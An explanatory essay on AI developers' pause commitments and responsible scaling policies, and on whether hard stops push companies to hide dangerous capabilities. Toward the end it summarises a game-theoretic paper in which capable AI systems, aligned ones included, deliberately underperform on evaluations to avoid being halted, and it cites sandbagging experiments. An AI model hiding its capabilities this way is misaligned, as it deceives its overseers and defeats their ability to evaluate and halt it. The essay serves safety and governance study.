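# Binding pause commitments for AI developers, and whether hard stops reward hiding capabilities

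## What is a pause commitment, and what makes one binding?

A pause commitment is a promise, or a legal duty, to stop training, using or releasing an AI model when certain conditions arise. Defenders argue that once stopping becomes expensive, a company will follow only a rule that was fixed in advance. Critics reply that the expense also gives the company a reason not to discover, or not to admit, that the conditions have arisen.

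Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build large language models, general-purpose systems that learn from enormous quantities of text. They cannot predict exactly what a new model will be able to do, and some possible abilities are dangerous, such as breaking into computer networks or guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. Many leading developers have therefore published a safety framework, a policy that defines levels of dangerous ability (capability thresholds) and the safeguards the company will need at each. Safeguards include filters that block harmful requests, monitoring of users, and security for the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model and remove its refusals.

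Most frameworks rest on if-then commitments. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or development if it needs time to prepare them. The pause is a fallback, since a company that has Y ready when X arrives doesn't have to stop. The prospect of stopping is supposed to act as a forcing function, meaning a public target or deadline that makes an organisation do work it would otherwise put off. A hard stop is the strictest kind of pause because it follows automatically once someone declares the condition met, and the company has no room to weigh the downsides.

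### The proposals of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. The proposed pause was unconditional, meaning it would have begun immediately, regardless of any model's test results.

The conditional version came from METR, a non-profit, then called ARC Evals, that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) proposed that each developer state which abilities it could handle safely with its current protections, and at what point it would have to stop until those protections improved. METR hoped to win over both people who wanted a moratorium and people who thought it too early to worry, since development would halt only where dangerous abilities had appeared, provided the tests were accurate enough. A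 month later it amended the page because readers feared it was offering conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate worldwide one.

An unconditional pause applies regardless of what is found about a particular model, so a company cannot escape it by testing badly, but it requires agreement from people who do not yet see a danger. A conditional pause requires much less agreement, but it takes effect only if a model is found to have crossed a threshold. Companies can therefore avoid it through concealment, which here means anything that keeps a crossed threshold from being declared, including not testing, interpreting doubtful results favourably, and lying.

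Anthropic had adopted the idea a week before METR's page appeared. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, effective 19 September 2023, Anthropic (2023) credited ARC Evals with the framework and committed to pause scaling or delay new models whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to comply with its own safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement written for the British government, described this pledge as perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. Sixteen companies promised their own frameworks at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025.

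### From a test result to a duty

Anthropic's 2025 policy included a threshold, called CBRN-3, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches this threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and deploy it.

The direct way to find out would be to recruit such people, give half of them the model and see how many succeed. Nobody can run that experiment, but the Carnegie Endowment describes three substitutes. Testers can set laboratory tasks with a harmless organism that poses similar difficulties. They can have a human expert play a future model, which shows where novices get stuck. The cheapest and most common method is a set of questions about biology or chemistry. Answering questions is easier than advising on a weapon, so a model that does poorly is probably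 not dangerous, but one that does well may or may not be.

Anthropic has run a test from the middle of this range, described in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the other also had a version of Anthropic's model, Claude, without its safeguards. Biodefence experts graded the plans, and those written with the Claude 4 models, especially Claude Opus 4, scored much higher and contained far fewer critical failures. The test did not measure whether participants could carry out their plans. In an earlier pilot in a real laboratory, which used basic protocols, Anthropic found no sign that the model helped, though everyone, including the internet-only group, did surprisingly well. The pilot had only eight participants, too few for a firm conclusion.

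Removing the safeguards in the larger trial is an example of elicitation, in which testers try to bring out the most a model can do. A model trained to refuse questions about pathogens will score badly on them even if it can produce the answers, and an attacker who gets past the refusals will get those answers. Testers therefore suppress refusals, supply tools, and sometimes train the model further on the task. Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. OpenAI's framework, as excerpted by METR, treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do.

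In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its third AI Safety Level (ASL-3), the package of safeguards attached to the CBRN-3 threshold. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* explains that the company had not established whether the model needed these safeguards, but could no longer rule it out. This is the grey zone, in which a company can't show that a risk is low or convincingly show that it is high. Under Anthropic's policy, the safeguards applied unless the company had determined that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold. Anthropic therefore added classifiers that check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow class of weapons information, and it paid outsiders to look for ways around them. It also put more than a hundred security controls on the model's weights, including two-person authorisation for access and a limit on how fast data can leave,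 which makes it hard to smuggle out a file that large.

No pause followed, because the safeguards were ready. METR reproduces the steps the policy prescribed if they had not been. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversaw compliance, could first approve quicker interim measures that gave the same assurance. If those failed, Anthropic would replace the model with a less capable one or, if the shortfall was in security, delete the weights. Meanwhile, it would not train any model of equal or greater ability until the security standard was in place.

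Tests also have to come early enough. In its first policy, Anthropic planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power, adjusted for improvements in training methods) and at least every three months. It aimed to have the tests trigger at one-sixth of the dangerous level. If danger begins at 12 units of effective compute, the tests should trigger at 2. A model that shows no warning sign just short of 2 can grow to nearly 8 before the next test, which is still below 12. This margin holds only if 12 is the correct estimate of where danger begins and ability rises with compute as the plan assumes. Anthropic conceded that performance might not scale linearly in the middle of a training run.

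### Training, internal use and release

"Pausing" can mean three things, which differ greatly in how much a developer gives up. A developer can halt a large training run before it produces a stronger model. It can stop its staff from using a finished model. Or it can withhold the model from the public while continuing everything else.

Which of these makes sense depends on which safeguard is missing. In METR's bioweapons example, a developer that cannot keep users from extracting dangerous help must not deploy the model, even internally. If the developer lacks security against theft, keeping the model from users solves little, because the weights are dangerous merely by existing. It should then secure them as well as it can and build no more models with such abilities until its security improves. Anthropic's first policy made the same distinction between "deployment" risks and "containment"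 risks, and counted internal use as deployment.

Companies have promised different kinds of stops. Of the twelve policies that METR compared in December 2025, nine contained conditions for halting release and eight for halting development, but only six contained both: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. Amazon, xAI and Naver had conditions only for halting release. OpenAI's policy required safeguards before the release of a model at its "High" level, and a halt to further development at its "Critical" level until the company had specified adequate safeguards.

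A developer that delays a release loses sales, but it can go on using the model and training its successor. If it halts training, it falls behind its competitors. Even then, its existing business continues. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised that partners would keep their access to current models during a pause, and that it would manage its finances so that it could afford one.

### Degrees of bindingness

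How binding a pause commitment is depends on who decides that the condition for pausing has been met, who can change the rule, and what happens to a company that ignores it.

| Form of commitment | Who declares the trigger | Who can change the rule | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated intention | The company, if it looks | The company, at any time | Embarrassment |
| Published policy | The company, using tests it has described | The company, by its own procedure | Criticism, lost trust, perhaps a regulator's attention |
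| Contract or board-level lock | The company, or an assessor named in the contract | Only the company together with the other party, or with a body outside management | Damages, a lost contract, or executives' jobs |
| Statute with penalties | Usually the company first; a regulator or court can dispute its finding | The legislature | Fines or court orders |

The Seoul commitments belong in the first row. Their signatories promised, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. When METR compiled its undated list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had published no framework, so there were no public thresholds for judging whether they kept the promise.

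Published policies vary widely in how much they leave to the company's discretion. Microsoft wrote that it would pause development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently mitigate. NVIDIA referred only to mechanisms for pausing "when necessary". xAI required its model to answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions on biology and chemistry before release. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk, so a recommendation to stop is only advisory. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve companies' documents, found the commitments so vague that outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company had kept them. The median framework scored about 18 per cent, and one that combined every company's best practices would have scored 54 per cent.

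A company can also rewrite a published policy. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still publicly committed "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped the pause commitment and introduced Risk Reports, periodic public assessments of the risk from its models. Even the earlier versions had an escape clause that let Anthropic relax its commitment if rivals went ahead without similar safeguards. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research group GovAI, had thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever pause. They still saw some value in the old pledge, because breaking it publicly would have drawn scrutiny and might have brought in regulators.

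A lock takes the decision to rewrite a commitment away from the people under pressure. Anthropic's first policy did this only in part. Changes needed the board's approval, after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public mission. That restrained management, but the trust had no veto. The policy also called for contracts requiring the firms that distribute Anthropic's models to follow its safety rules. Those contracts would let Anthropic enforce the rules against its distributors, but not the reverse. A true contractual lock would let an outsider enforce the pause against the developer.

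Statutes can turn a company's own policy into a legal duty. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, though they still define the thresholds themselves. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to a pause rule, because signatories may proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable.

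In each of these cases the developer makes the first finding. Anthropic's 2023 policy required the company to stop training after a positive test while it analysed the risk. But if the company then concluded that the test had been too cautious, it could write new tests, amend the policy and resume training. Heavier fines or stricter limits on amendments would still leave that judgement to the company. Someone else would have to make it instead, either a regulator with its own tests or an embedded evaluator, an independent assessor with continuing, employee-like access inside the company.

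## Why might a hard stop lead a company to hide what its models can do?

Under a hard stop, a developer must halt work if it concludes that its own model has dangerous capabilities, but the evidence is often too weak to settle the question. Staff who want to continue may then lean towards concluding that the model is safe enough, perhaps without noticing. If they do, outsiders will think the model safer than they would have without the rule.

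### Testimony from inside Anthropic

Holden Karnofsky has described this pressure from experience. He worked with METR on the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023 and later led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy. When the new version came out in February 2026, he explained at length why he had wanted the change.

Karnofsky's complaint concerned the thresholds above CBRN-3, especially the next weapons threshold and the higher of the two thresholds for models that speed up AI research. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable probability that its models would reach these within two years. People generally understood the policy to require that Anthropic then protect its model weights against state-backed hackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do this in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the use of models so tightly that the effect would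 be similar.

Declaring that a model had crossed one of these thresholds could therefore have severely damaged the company. Karnofsky also thought it would have done the public little good, because rivals would have carried on and most observers would have thought the halt was a false alarm. He wrote of "distortive pressures" on Anthropic's risk assessment. He felt pressure to declare that the models lacked the dangerous abilities, and pressure to declare that the safeguards were on track to be strong enough. Either declaration would have avoided a stop.

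Karnofsky's account is testimony about a motive. He says he does not think Anthropic actually made unreasonable calls, so his account is not evidence that the company hid anything. He also has an interest in the matter. Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported in *Fortune* that Anthropic had hired him that January without announcing it, and that he is married to its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei. His biography at the Carnegie Endowment discloses financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He has said elsewhere that almost everything he advocates would lower the value of those holdings, if it affected them at all. He was speaking about his advocacy in general, and the remark is hard to apply to a change that freed Anthropic from a possible halt.

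Even so, his account deserves some weight, because admitting that commercial pressure influenced his company's safety assessments reflects poorly on his employer. But he offered the admission as a reason for dropping the rule, and outsiders have no independent record to check it against.

Williams and Freund restate the argument as a perverse incentive. Anthropic had a reason not to declare that it had reached a higher threshold, because reaching one would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause. They are summarising the company's own justification, so their version clarifies Karnofsky's but doesn't corroborate it. They add a second perverse incentive, which comes from the escape clause. If Anthropic had kept the pause commitment and later invoked the clause, it would have had a reason to argue that its own model added little to the existing risk, even if it added a lot. An escape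 clause makes a stop less burdensome, but the company still has a stake in its own risk estimate.

### The grey zone

The argument depends largely on test results being unclear. If a result were obvious, a company could deny it only by lying, and many people would know. Karnofsky's main example shows that the tests are far from giving clear answers.

More than nine months after Anthropic put ASL-3 safeguards on Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, Karnofsky reported that the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. It had made a considerable effort to find out, including a well-resourced randomised controlled trial whose results had yet to appear, but it had not established that the risk was low either.

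The early proposals assumed that a company would reach a recognisable line and, if it felt unable to stop alone, would announce that its own systems now posed an immediate danger. Governments would then act. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single line that comes early enough to prevent serious risk and late enough to convince the world. Anthropic calls this problem a "zone of ambiguity", according to AiNews' *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy with Risk Reports*.

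Researchers outside the company also find thresholds hard to apply. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which tries to derive common thresholds from estimates of expected harm, reports that data on biological risk are scarcer than data on cyber risk. A key gap is the lack of expert estimates of how much a model helps at each stage of making a weapon. On the risk that people lose control of AI systems, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that abilities may interact in poorly understood ways, which would make it hard to tell when a model had crossed even an agreed threshold.

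This kind of doubt lets assessors slant their conclusions without saying anything false. Anthropic's two biology trials, for example, pointed in different directions. An assessor who stresses the better plans that participants wrote with Claude will find it hard to rule out the danger. Another could stress the disappointing laboratory pilot, or the difficulty of turning a plan into a weapon, and conclude that the model is still below the threshold.

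When it is unclear whether a model is dangerous, the burden of proof determines whether the company must stop. If it must stop only once it has shown that the model is dangerous, it can continue while it is in doubt and has nothing to conceal during that time. Anthropic's 2025 policy reversed the burden, which is more cautious, but the company still decided for itself whether a model was far enough below the threshold.

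In May 2025 Anthropic made two determinations of this sort about Claude Opus 4. It could not rule out that the model needed ASL-3 safeguards, which were ready, but it did rule out that the model needed ASL-4 safeguards, which were nowhere near ready. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* complained that the company had not publicly defined ASL-4. Both determinations may well have been correct. But Anthropic could admit uncertainty about ASL-3 without having to stop, whereas the same admission about ASL-4 might have meant a halt.

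### Forms of concealment, from mildest to gravest

Concealment covers conduct of very different gravity. The mildest forms involve no false statement and perhaps no guilty knowledge.

| Form | What the company does | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Not testing | Leaves the question open or puts it off | A duty to test by a certain point |
| Weak elicitation | Tests without the effort that would bring out the model's full ability | Stronger tests by someone else |
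| Favourable reading | Treats doubtful results as showing that the model is below the threshold | Access to the underlying results |
| Moving the threshold | Redefines the dangerous level so that the model no longer reaches it | A comparison of the old and new texts |
| Withholding | Knows that the model has crossed the threshold and does not tell those who should know | An inspection, a leak or a duty to report |
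| Lying | States that the model is below the threshold while knowing otherwise | Proof of what the company knew |

Deliberate cases of the milder forms of hiding are hard to distinguish from innocent ones, which are common. Testers may fail to bring out a model's full abilities because they are in a hurry, or because nobody has yet discovered a technique that would bring out more. They can never prove that they have reached a model's limit, so an outsider who suspects a half-hearted test has to run a better one.

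A company can also have good reasons to move a threshold, since its first definition may be poor. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. When a journalist asked in 2025 why it had not published a definition, a spokesperson said the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to a revision of October 2024. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy again and dropped a threshold for models that could do all the work of one of its entry-level researchers. As Williams and Freund explain, the only remaining threshold for AI research is a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anyone can compare the versions, so such changes hide nothing about a particular model, but the company may never have to announce that a model has crossed the old threshold.

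How much a company hides depends heavily on what the law requires it to disclose. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, warns that if officials can't see into AI development, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before they knew it existed. The paper calls for mandatory reporting of capabilities and protection for whistleblowers. It also concedes that benchmarks, the standard question sets developers use to compare models, often miss important abilities, so a regulator with a complete set of scores would still be unsure how much risk a model posed.

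A company that doesn't test a model, tries only weakly to elicit its capabilities, or interprets the results favourably can say, often truthfully, that it did not know what the model could do. Withholding results or lying about them requires knowledge, so people, and probably documents, could prove it. A company under pressure is therefore more likely to drift into the milder forms of hiding than to lie outright, and this drift is harder to detect and punish.

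### When hiding pays

A simple model makes the incentive easier to see. It is illustrative, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose a company knows that its model has crossed a threshold. Declaring this costs it D, mostly the income and competitive position that it loses during the stop. If it hides the fact instead, someone finds out with probability q. The company then bears D anyway, plus a penalty F for the deception, such as fines and lost trust. If nobody finds out, it pays nothing. The expected cost of hiding is q × (D + F), and hiding pays when this is less than D, that is, when

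q < D / (D + F).

| Cost of declaring (D) | Penalty for hiding (F) | Hiding pays if the chance of discovery is below |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 67% |
| 100 | 400 | 20% |
| 10 | 50 | 17% |

If declaring a capability costs a company 100 (D), and being caught hiding it costs the same 100 plus a penalty of 50 (F), a company that expects an even chance of discovery will hide, because hiding has an expected cost of 75. Declaring costs less only if the chance of discovery is above 67 per cent. Raising the penalty eightfold lowers that break-even point to 20 per cent. The break-even point depends only on the ratio of F to D, so cutting the cost of declaring to a tenth while leaving the penalty at 50 lowers it slightly further, to about 17 per cent.

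Anthropic's decision of May 2025 resembles the last row. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic began preparing the safeguards when its latest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not yet need them. By the time Claude Opus 4 arrived, admitting doubt about whether it needed them meant switching on protections that already existed. Anthropic deserves credit for its openness, but that openness is little evidence of what a company would do if the same admission stopped its main business.

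Mild concealment, such as a generous reading of doubtful data, has a low chance of discovery and a low penalty, because a critic has to show that it was not an honest mistake. If F is only 5 and D is 100, the company is better off with the generous reading unless the chance of discovery exceeds 95 per cent.

The model is difficult to apply to Anthropic. Karnofsky writes that he does not believe any leading company would pause for long, on its own, because of a policy like this, and Williams and Freund had also doubted that Anthropic would. If they are right, a company that declared a crossed threshold would probably have broken its promise openly. D is then the cost of pausing or the cost of breaking the promise, whichever is smaller. Suppose that a pause would cost 100, an open breach would cost 30, and F is 50. Hiding is then worthwhile if the chance of being caught is below 38 per cent,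 instead of 67. A pledge that a company does not expect to keep would therefore distort its assessments less than a real hard stop would, but it would still distort them somewhat and would not make the company pause.

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) examines a related problem in economics, in which people can report their own violations to an authority. Someone will report if the sanction for doing so is equal to, or slightly less than, the sanction he could expect on average by staying silent, and he will be no more willing to commit the violation. In the first row of the table, with a 30 per cent chance of discovery, silence has an expected cost of 45, so a company would own up if doing so cost less than 45 and discovery still cost 150. An environmental agency can offer such a discount by reducing a fine. With a hard stop, most of the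 cost of owning up is the stop itself, so a discount would mean a shorter or narrower stop.

### Why a company may prefer not to test

So far the company has known what its model can do. It may do better not to find out.

Polinsky and Shavell (2006), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, examined this problem for ordinary products. If a firm already has information about a danger, consumers are better off when the law requires the firm to disclose it. But a firm that may withhold bad results has more reason to investigate, since it can still publicise good ones. Mandatory disclosure removes that option, so firms learn less about their own products. Polinsky and Shavell find the same effect when firms are liable only for negligence, but not under strict liability, where a firm pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless and so is indifferent about revealing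 what it knows.

A hard stop resembles compulsory disclosure with a heavier consequence. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that a new model is over the threshold. As before, D is 100, F is 50, and someone else will discover a crossed threshold 30 per cent of the time. Suppose also that the penalty on discovery is only 10 if the company never tested, because it can plead ignorance.

| Policy | Expected cost with D = 100 | Expected cost with D = 10 |
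|---|---|---|
| Test, and declare a crossed threshold | 40 | 4 |
| Test, and hide a crossed threshold | 18 | 7.2 |
| Do not test | 13.2 | 2.4 |

Not testing costs the company least in both columns if it places no value on knowing what its model can do. With D at 100, a company that values the knowledge at more than 4.8 will test and then hide a bad result. Valuing the knowledge more would not lead it to declare, because it keeps the knowledge even if it hides the result. With D at 10, a company that values the knowledge at more than 1.6 will test and declare a bad result. A low cost of declaring does not guarantee testing, but it means that a company that tests to learn what its model can do will also disclose a bad result.

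The analogy with product risks is imperfect. Polinsky and Shavell study firms whose customers can respond to what they learn, but the victims of an AI catastrophe would mostly be strangers, and their losses could exceed what the developer could pay. Even strict liability might therefore leave the developer with a reason to stay ignorant.

Under some safety frameworks, a company cannot avoid a stop simply by not testing for dangerous capabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes one from the developer Magic. If Magic's models pass certain scores on public and private benchmarks before it has adequate tests for dangerous capabilities, it will halt further development until those tests are ready. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar effect, since the company had not shown that a model it had yet to assess was far below the threshold. But a company under such rules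 still chooses how thoroughly to test and how to interpret the results.

### What the model leaves out

For a company to hide a known result, many employees must stay silent, and some will refuse, resign or talk. The chance of discovery therefore rises with the number who know. This is another reason to expect mild concealment more often than lying, because a tester can skip one round of elicitation without anyone else's help.

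Conscience discourages people from hiding a model's capabilities only if they think hiding them does harm. Karnofsky expected that one company halting alone would bring little public benefit and could even encourage rivals. Someone who sincerely holds that view may think that interpreting an ambiguous test result generously serves safety, because it keeps a careful company in the lead. Staff who would never lie for money could still slant a result for that reason. The model assumes that companies conceal capabilities for profit, so it probably understates the pressure in a company whose employees believe in its mission.

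Some staff gain from an honest declaration, so a commitment can strengthen those who want candour even as it gives others more reason to hide capabilities. Karnofsky credits Anthropic's policy with getting its researchers to prioritise filters against misuse, which required help from departments with other concerns. He also says that after the company published a report on its ASL-3 safeguards, when someone proposed loosening a protection, colleagues would point out that the company would have to explain the change in the next update.

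Rivals affect both D and q. A company that stops falls further behind each month if its rivals keep working, but loses much less if they stop too. Rivals can also test the company's released models and publicise what they find, but not models it uses only internally.

A company that expects to have adequate safeguards in six months may hope to hide a result until then and never have to stop, which makes hiding more attractive than the formula suggests. But if the model is as harmful as the threshold implies, releasing it could lead to a disaster that ruins the company, and prudent managers would count that risk as a reason not to hide the result.

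Companies would still have reasons to hide capabilities without a hard stop. Stronger safeguards cost money and annoy customers, and declaring a model dangerous may attract regulators. Under Anthropic's new arrangements, the company still sets its own goals and decides what to redact from its Risk Reports, and Williams and Freund say that it will in effect be "grading its own homework". The argument supports only the claim that a large, automatic penalty makes an existing conflict of interest worse.

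### The same incentive applied to AI systems

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, derives a similar result in which the AI system itself hides what it can do. The paper treats an AI as if it had preferences, based on its behavior, without making claims about its inner states. The paper is about bargaining between humans and AI, and the result on hiding is one step in a longer argument.

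In Mohseni's game, an AI is either weak or highly capable. It is also, independently, either aligned, meaning that it gives some weight to human interests, or misaligned. A weak AI can only appear weak, but a capable one can show its ability or hide it. Hiding lowers its payoff, and an evaluation detects the hiding with a certain probability. Humans see the result, but not whether the AI is aligned, and decide whether to halt it.

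Humans would halt any AI they knew to be capable, because on average the harm from misaligned ones outweighs the benefit from aligned ones. They let an AI continue if it appears weak. A capable AI that shows its ability therefore gets nothing, while one that hides it gets the value of continuing whenever the evaluation fails to detect it. If V is that value, q is the chance of detection and c is what the AI loses by hiding, then it does better by hiding when c is less than (1 − q) × V. Mohseni proves that under these conditions every capable AI hides in every pure-strategy equilibrium, meaning every stable outcome in which no player randomises. Evaluations then no longer reveal capability, and hiding doesn't indicate misalignment, because aligned AIs hide too.

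In an invented example, an aligned capable AI is worth 20 to humans and a misaligned one −80. The two are equally likely, so a capable AI is worth −30 on average, while a weak AI is worth 10. If V is 10 and the evaluation detects hiding 40 per cent of the time, a capable AI hides whenever the act of hiding itself reduces its payoff by less than 6. If one AI in five is capable, humans gain 8 on average when evaluations are honest, but only 4.4 when capable AIs hide.

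Even the aligned AI conceals its capabilities. It is worth 20 to humans, who would halt it only because they cannot tell it from a misaligned one, so concealment serves their interests as well as its own. Employees who believe their company should stay in the race could reason the same way.

The proof depends on several assumptions, some of them demanding:

- Humans halt on capability alone. An if-then commitment fits that premise only when the safeguards are missing.
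- Capable AIs must be fairly rare, at most 36 per cent of the total with the numbers above. If they are more common, humans would no longer trust an appearance of weakness, and the game has no pure-strategy equilibrium.
- Humans learn nothing about alignment from any other source. A reliable test of alignment would let them halt only the dangerous systems.
- Detection leads to a halt and nothing worse. In the company model this would mean setting F to zero, in which case free concealment always pays unless discovery is certain. With V at 10, q at 40 per cent and c at 1, an extra penalty above 12.5 would make hiding unprofitable.
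- The AI gains from continuing, understands that a high score would end its operation, and can act on this.

Evidence for the last assumption is partial. Mohseni cites experiments in which van der Weij and colleagues got language models to deliberately underperform on capability tests, but these don't show that a model would do so unprompted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes models that can distinguish tests from real use, which a system would need to do in order to hide capabilities selectively. Mohseni's result is a theorem about an idealised game, and he offers no observations of AI systems hiding capabilities to avoid a halt. He discloses that he used Claude, Anthropic's model, for help with the mathematics and prose, and says that he reviewed the proofs independently.

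Mohseni concludes that a decision to halt AI should not depend only on capability. Even a developer that wanted to declare every crossed threshold could miss one if its model deliberately underperformed. A developer that preferred not to look hard would be the least likely to notice.

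## What is the case for fixing the stopping rule in advance?

A stopping rule may be better than no rule even if it tempts a company to hide what its models can do. Without one, managers decide whether to stop only after the dangerous model exists and money is at stake. Defenders of rules expect even honest, capable managers to get that decision wrong.

### Time inconsistency

The argument comes from economics. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a policymaker who makes the best choice at every moment can end up worse off than one who follows a rule. In one of their examples, the government would prefer that nobody built houses on a flood plain, but once the houses exist, its best choice is to pay for dams and levees. People foresee this, so they build there. If they knew the government would never build flood defences, they would live elsewhere.

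In the formal version, a policymaker chooses policies p₁ and p₂ in two periods, and people make decisions x₁ and x₂. The result, S, depends on all four, and people choose x₁ partly by guessing p₂. By the second period x₁ is in the past, so the policymaker ignores it when choosing p₂. A plan made at the start would also take account of this term:

(∂x₁/∂p₂) × (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ × ∂x₂/∂x₁)

The factor on the left measures how strongly people's early decisions respond to the policy they expect later, and the bracket measures how much those decisions affect the result. Unless one of them is zero, the policymaker will later want to depart from the plan that was best at the start, a problem called time inconsistency. Kydland and Prescott stress that the policymaker need not be "stupid or evil", or even short-sighted, for this to happen.

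A hypothetical example shows how this could happen at an AI company. A developer expects its next model to cross a capability threshold in a year, and it values the release at 100. Safeguards can be ready in time only if several departments put other work aside, at a cost of 20. If the safeguards aren't ready, the company can either stop and lose 70 in sales and competitive position, or continue and face what it estimates as 40 in expected damage to itself.

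| What happens at the threshold | Value to the company |
|---|---|
| Safeguards are ready and the model goes out | 80 |
| Safeguards are not ready and the company goes on | 60 |
| Safeguards are not ready and the company stops | 30 |

In January the managers announce that they will stop if the safeguards are not ready, and they mean it. If the departments believe them, they do the safeguard work to protect their own products, and the company gets 80 without ever stopping. But if the work is not done by December, stopping leaves the company with 30 and going on leaves it with 60, so the managers go on, even though their aims have not changed since January. The department heads could see this coming, so they never put their other work aside, and the company ends up with 60 when it could have had 80.

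In this case, a rule helps only by changing what people do beforehand because they expect a stop. If they would prepare the same way without the rule, Kydland and Prescott's argument gives the company no reason to bind itself.

### Binding oneself

The economist Thomas Schelling studied a related problem, in which a person's own preferences change. His lecture *Ethics, Law, and Self-Command* describes decisions that someone feels differently about when the time comes to act, and would make differently if he could settle them in advance. Schelling's examples include staying awake, panicking and going on spending binges.

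Schelling (1980), in *The Intimate Contest for Self-Command*, opens with the passage of the *Odyssey* in which Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast, and tie him tighter if he begs for release. The same image appears in the dispute about Anthropic's policy, where one critic wrote that the company's employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound Anthropic to a mast. Karnofsky accepts that people easily got that impression and that Anthropic was responsible for it. He adds that the company had always been able to revise the policy, an option Odysseus did not have once he was tied.

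A binding commitment changes what a person will want to do when the time comes. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Any higher price would now leave him worse off than walking away, and he can prove this to the seller. In the invented case above, the developer would stop in December if continuing meant forfeiting more than 30.

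Schelling also saw that such a device fails if the seller pays the third party to cancel the bet. A developer that had signed a contract to pause could likewise ask its partner to release it, and a partner that earned money from the developer's models might well agree. Schelling's remedy is to bet with many people, so that paying them all to cancel costs too much.

### Motivated reasoning at the threshold

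Managers who must decide at the time whether to stop have strong reasons to judge the danger tolerable. With a hard stop set in advance, they only have to determine whether the model has crossed the threshold. Medical researchers fix stopping rules before a clinical trial begins for much the same reason.

But Karnofsky felt the pressure to reach convenient conclusions while Anthropic's rule was still in force. Under the rule, motivated reasoning affected how the model was measured instead of the decision about whether to stop. That helps only if measurement leaves less room for wishful thinking than an open weighing of benefits and drawbacks.

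A company can remove some of that leeway in advance. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked on refining responsible scaling policies, defended them in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023). He praised Anthropic for specifying which test results would trigger stronger safeguards, though he also called the tests "extremely rough and preliminary". A commenter on the piece, who had helped draft Anthropic's testing method, pointed out that a model passed a task if it succeeded in as few as 10 per cent of attempts, and that testers were to spend about $1,000 of computing power on each task. Minimums like these make a half-hearted test easier to recognise.

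The wording of the threshold matters too. Schelling observed that a commitment usually has to be qualitative to be convincing. A union that insists on exactly $2.07½ an hour can be asked why it would not take $2.02¼, while one that stands on a principle such as profit-sharing has a firmer position. By the same reasoning, a company that promises to stop if its model answers more than one restricted question in twenty will soon be asked why the limit is not two. A qualitative threshold, such as significant help to a novice, is harder to bargain over, but a company can more easily argue that its model has not reached it. Schelling called this casuistry, and noted that someone who wants to escape a commitment looks for a persuasive way to reinterpret it. A numerical threshold is therefore better suited to a rule that is hard to amend, and a qualitative one to a rule where an outsider judges whether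 the model has reached it.

### Whether outsiders can notice a breach

Kydland and Prescott recommended simple, easily understood rules, so that any departure would be obvious. They also wanted the rules to be slow and difficult to change except in emergencies, and suggested that new rules on taxes and money take effect only two years after Congress passed them. Christiano made a similar case for published pause conditions, which would give outsiders a focal point for debate and for pressure on the company.

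The February 2026 rewrite partly supports this. Anthropic had published its old policy, so critics could see that the new one dropped the pause commitment. One critic said Anthropic had broken a meaningful promise that people had based career decisions on. Karnofsky guessed that there was some truth in such claims, but said he had seen few specifics about who had promised what. The old text also slowed the change. Karnofsky began pushing for it in February 2025, and it took him a year, even though he worked on the policy full-time and Anthropic was formally free to amend it.

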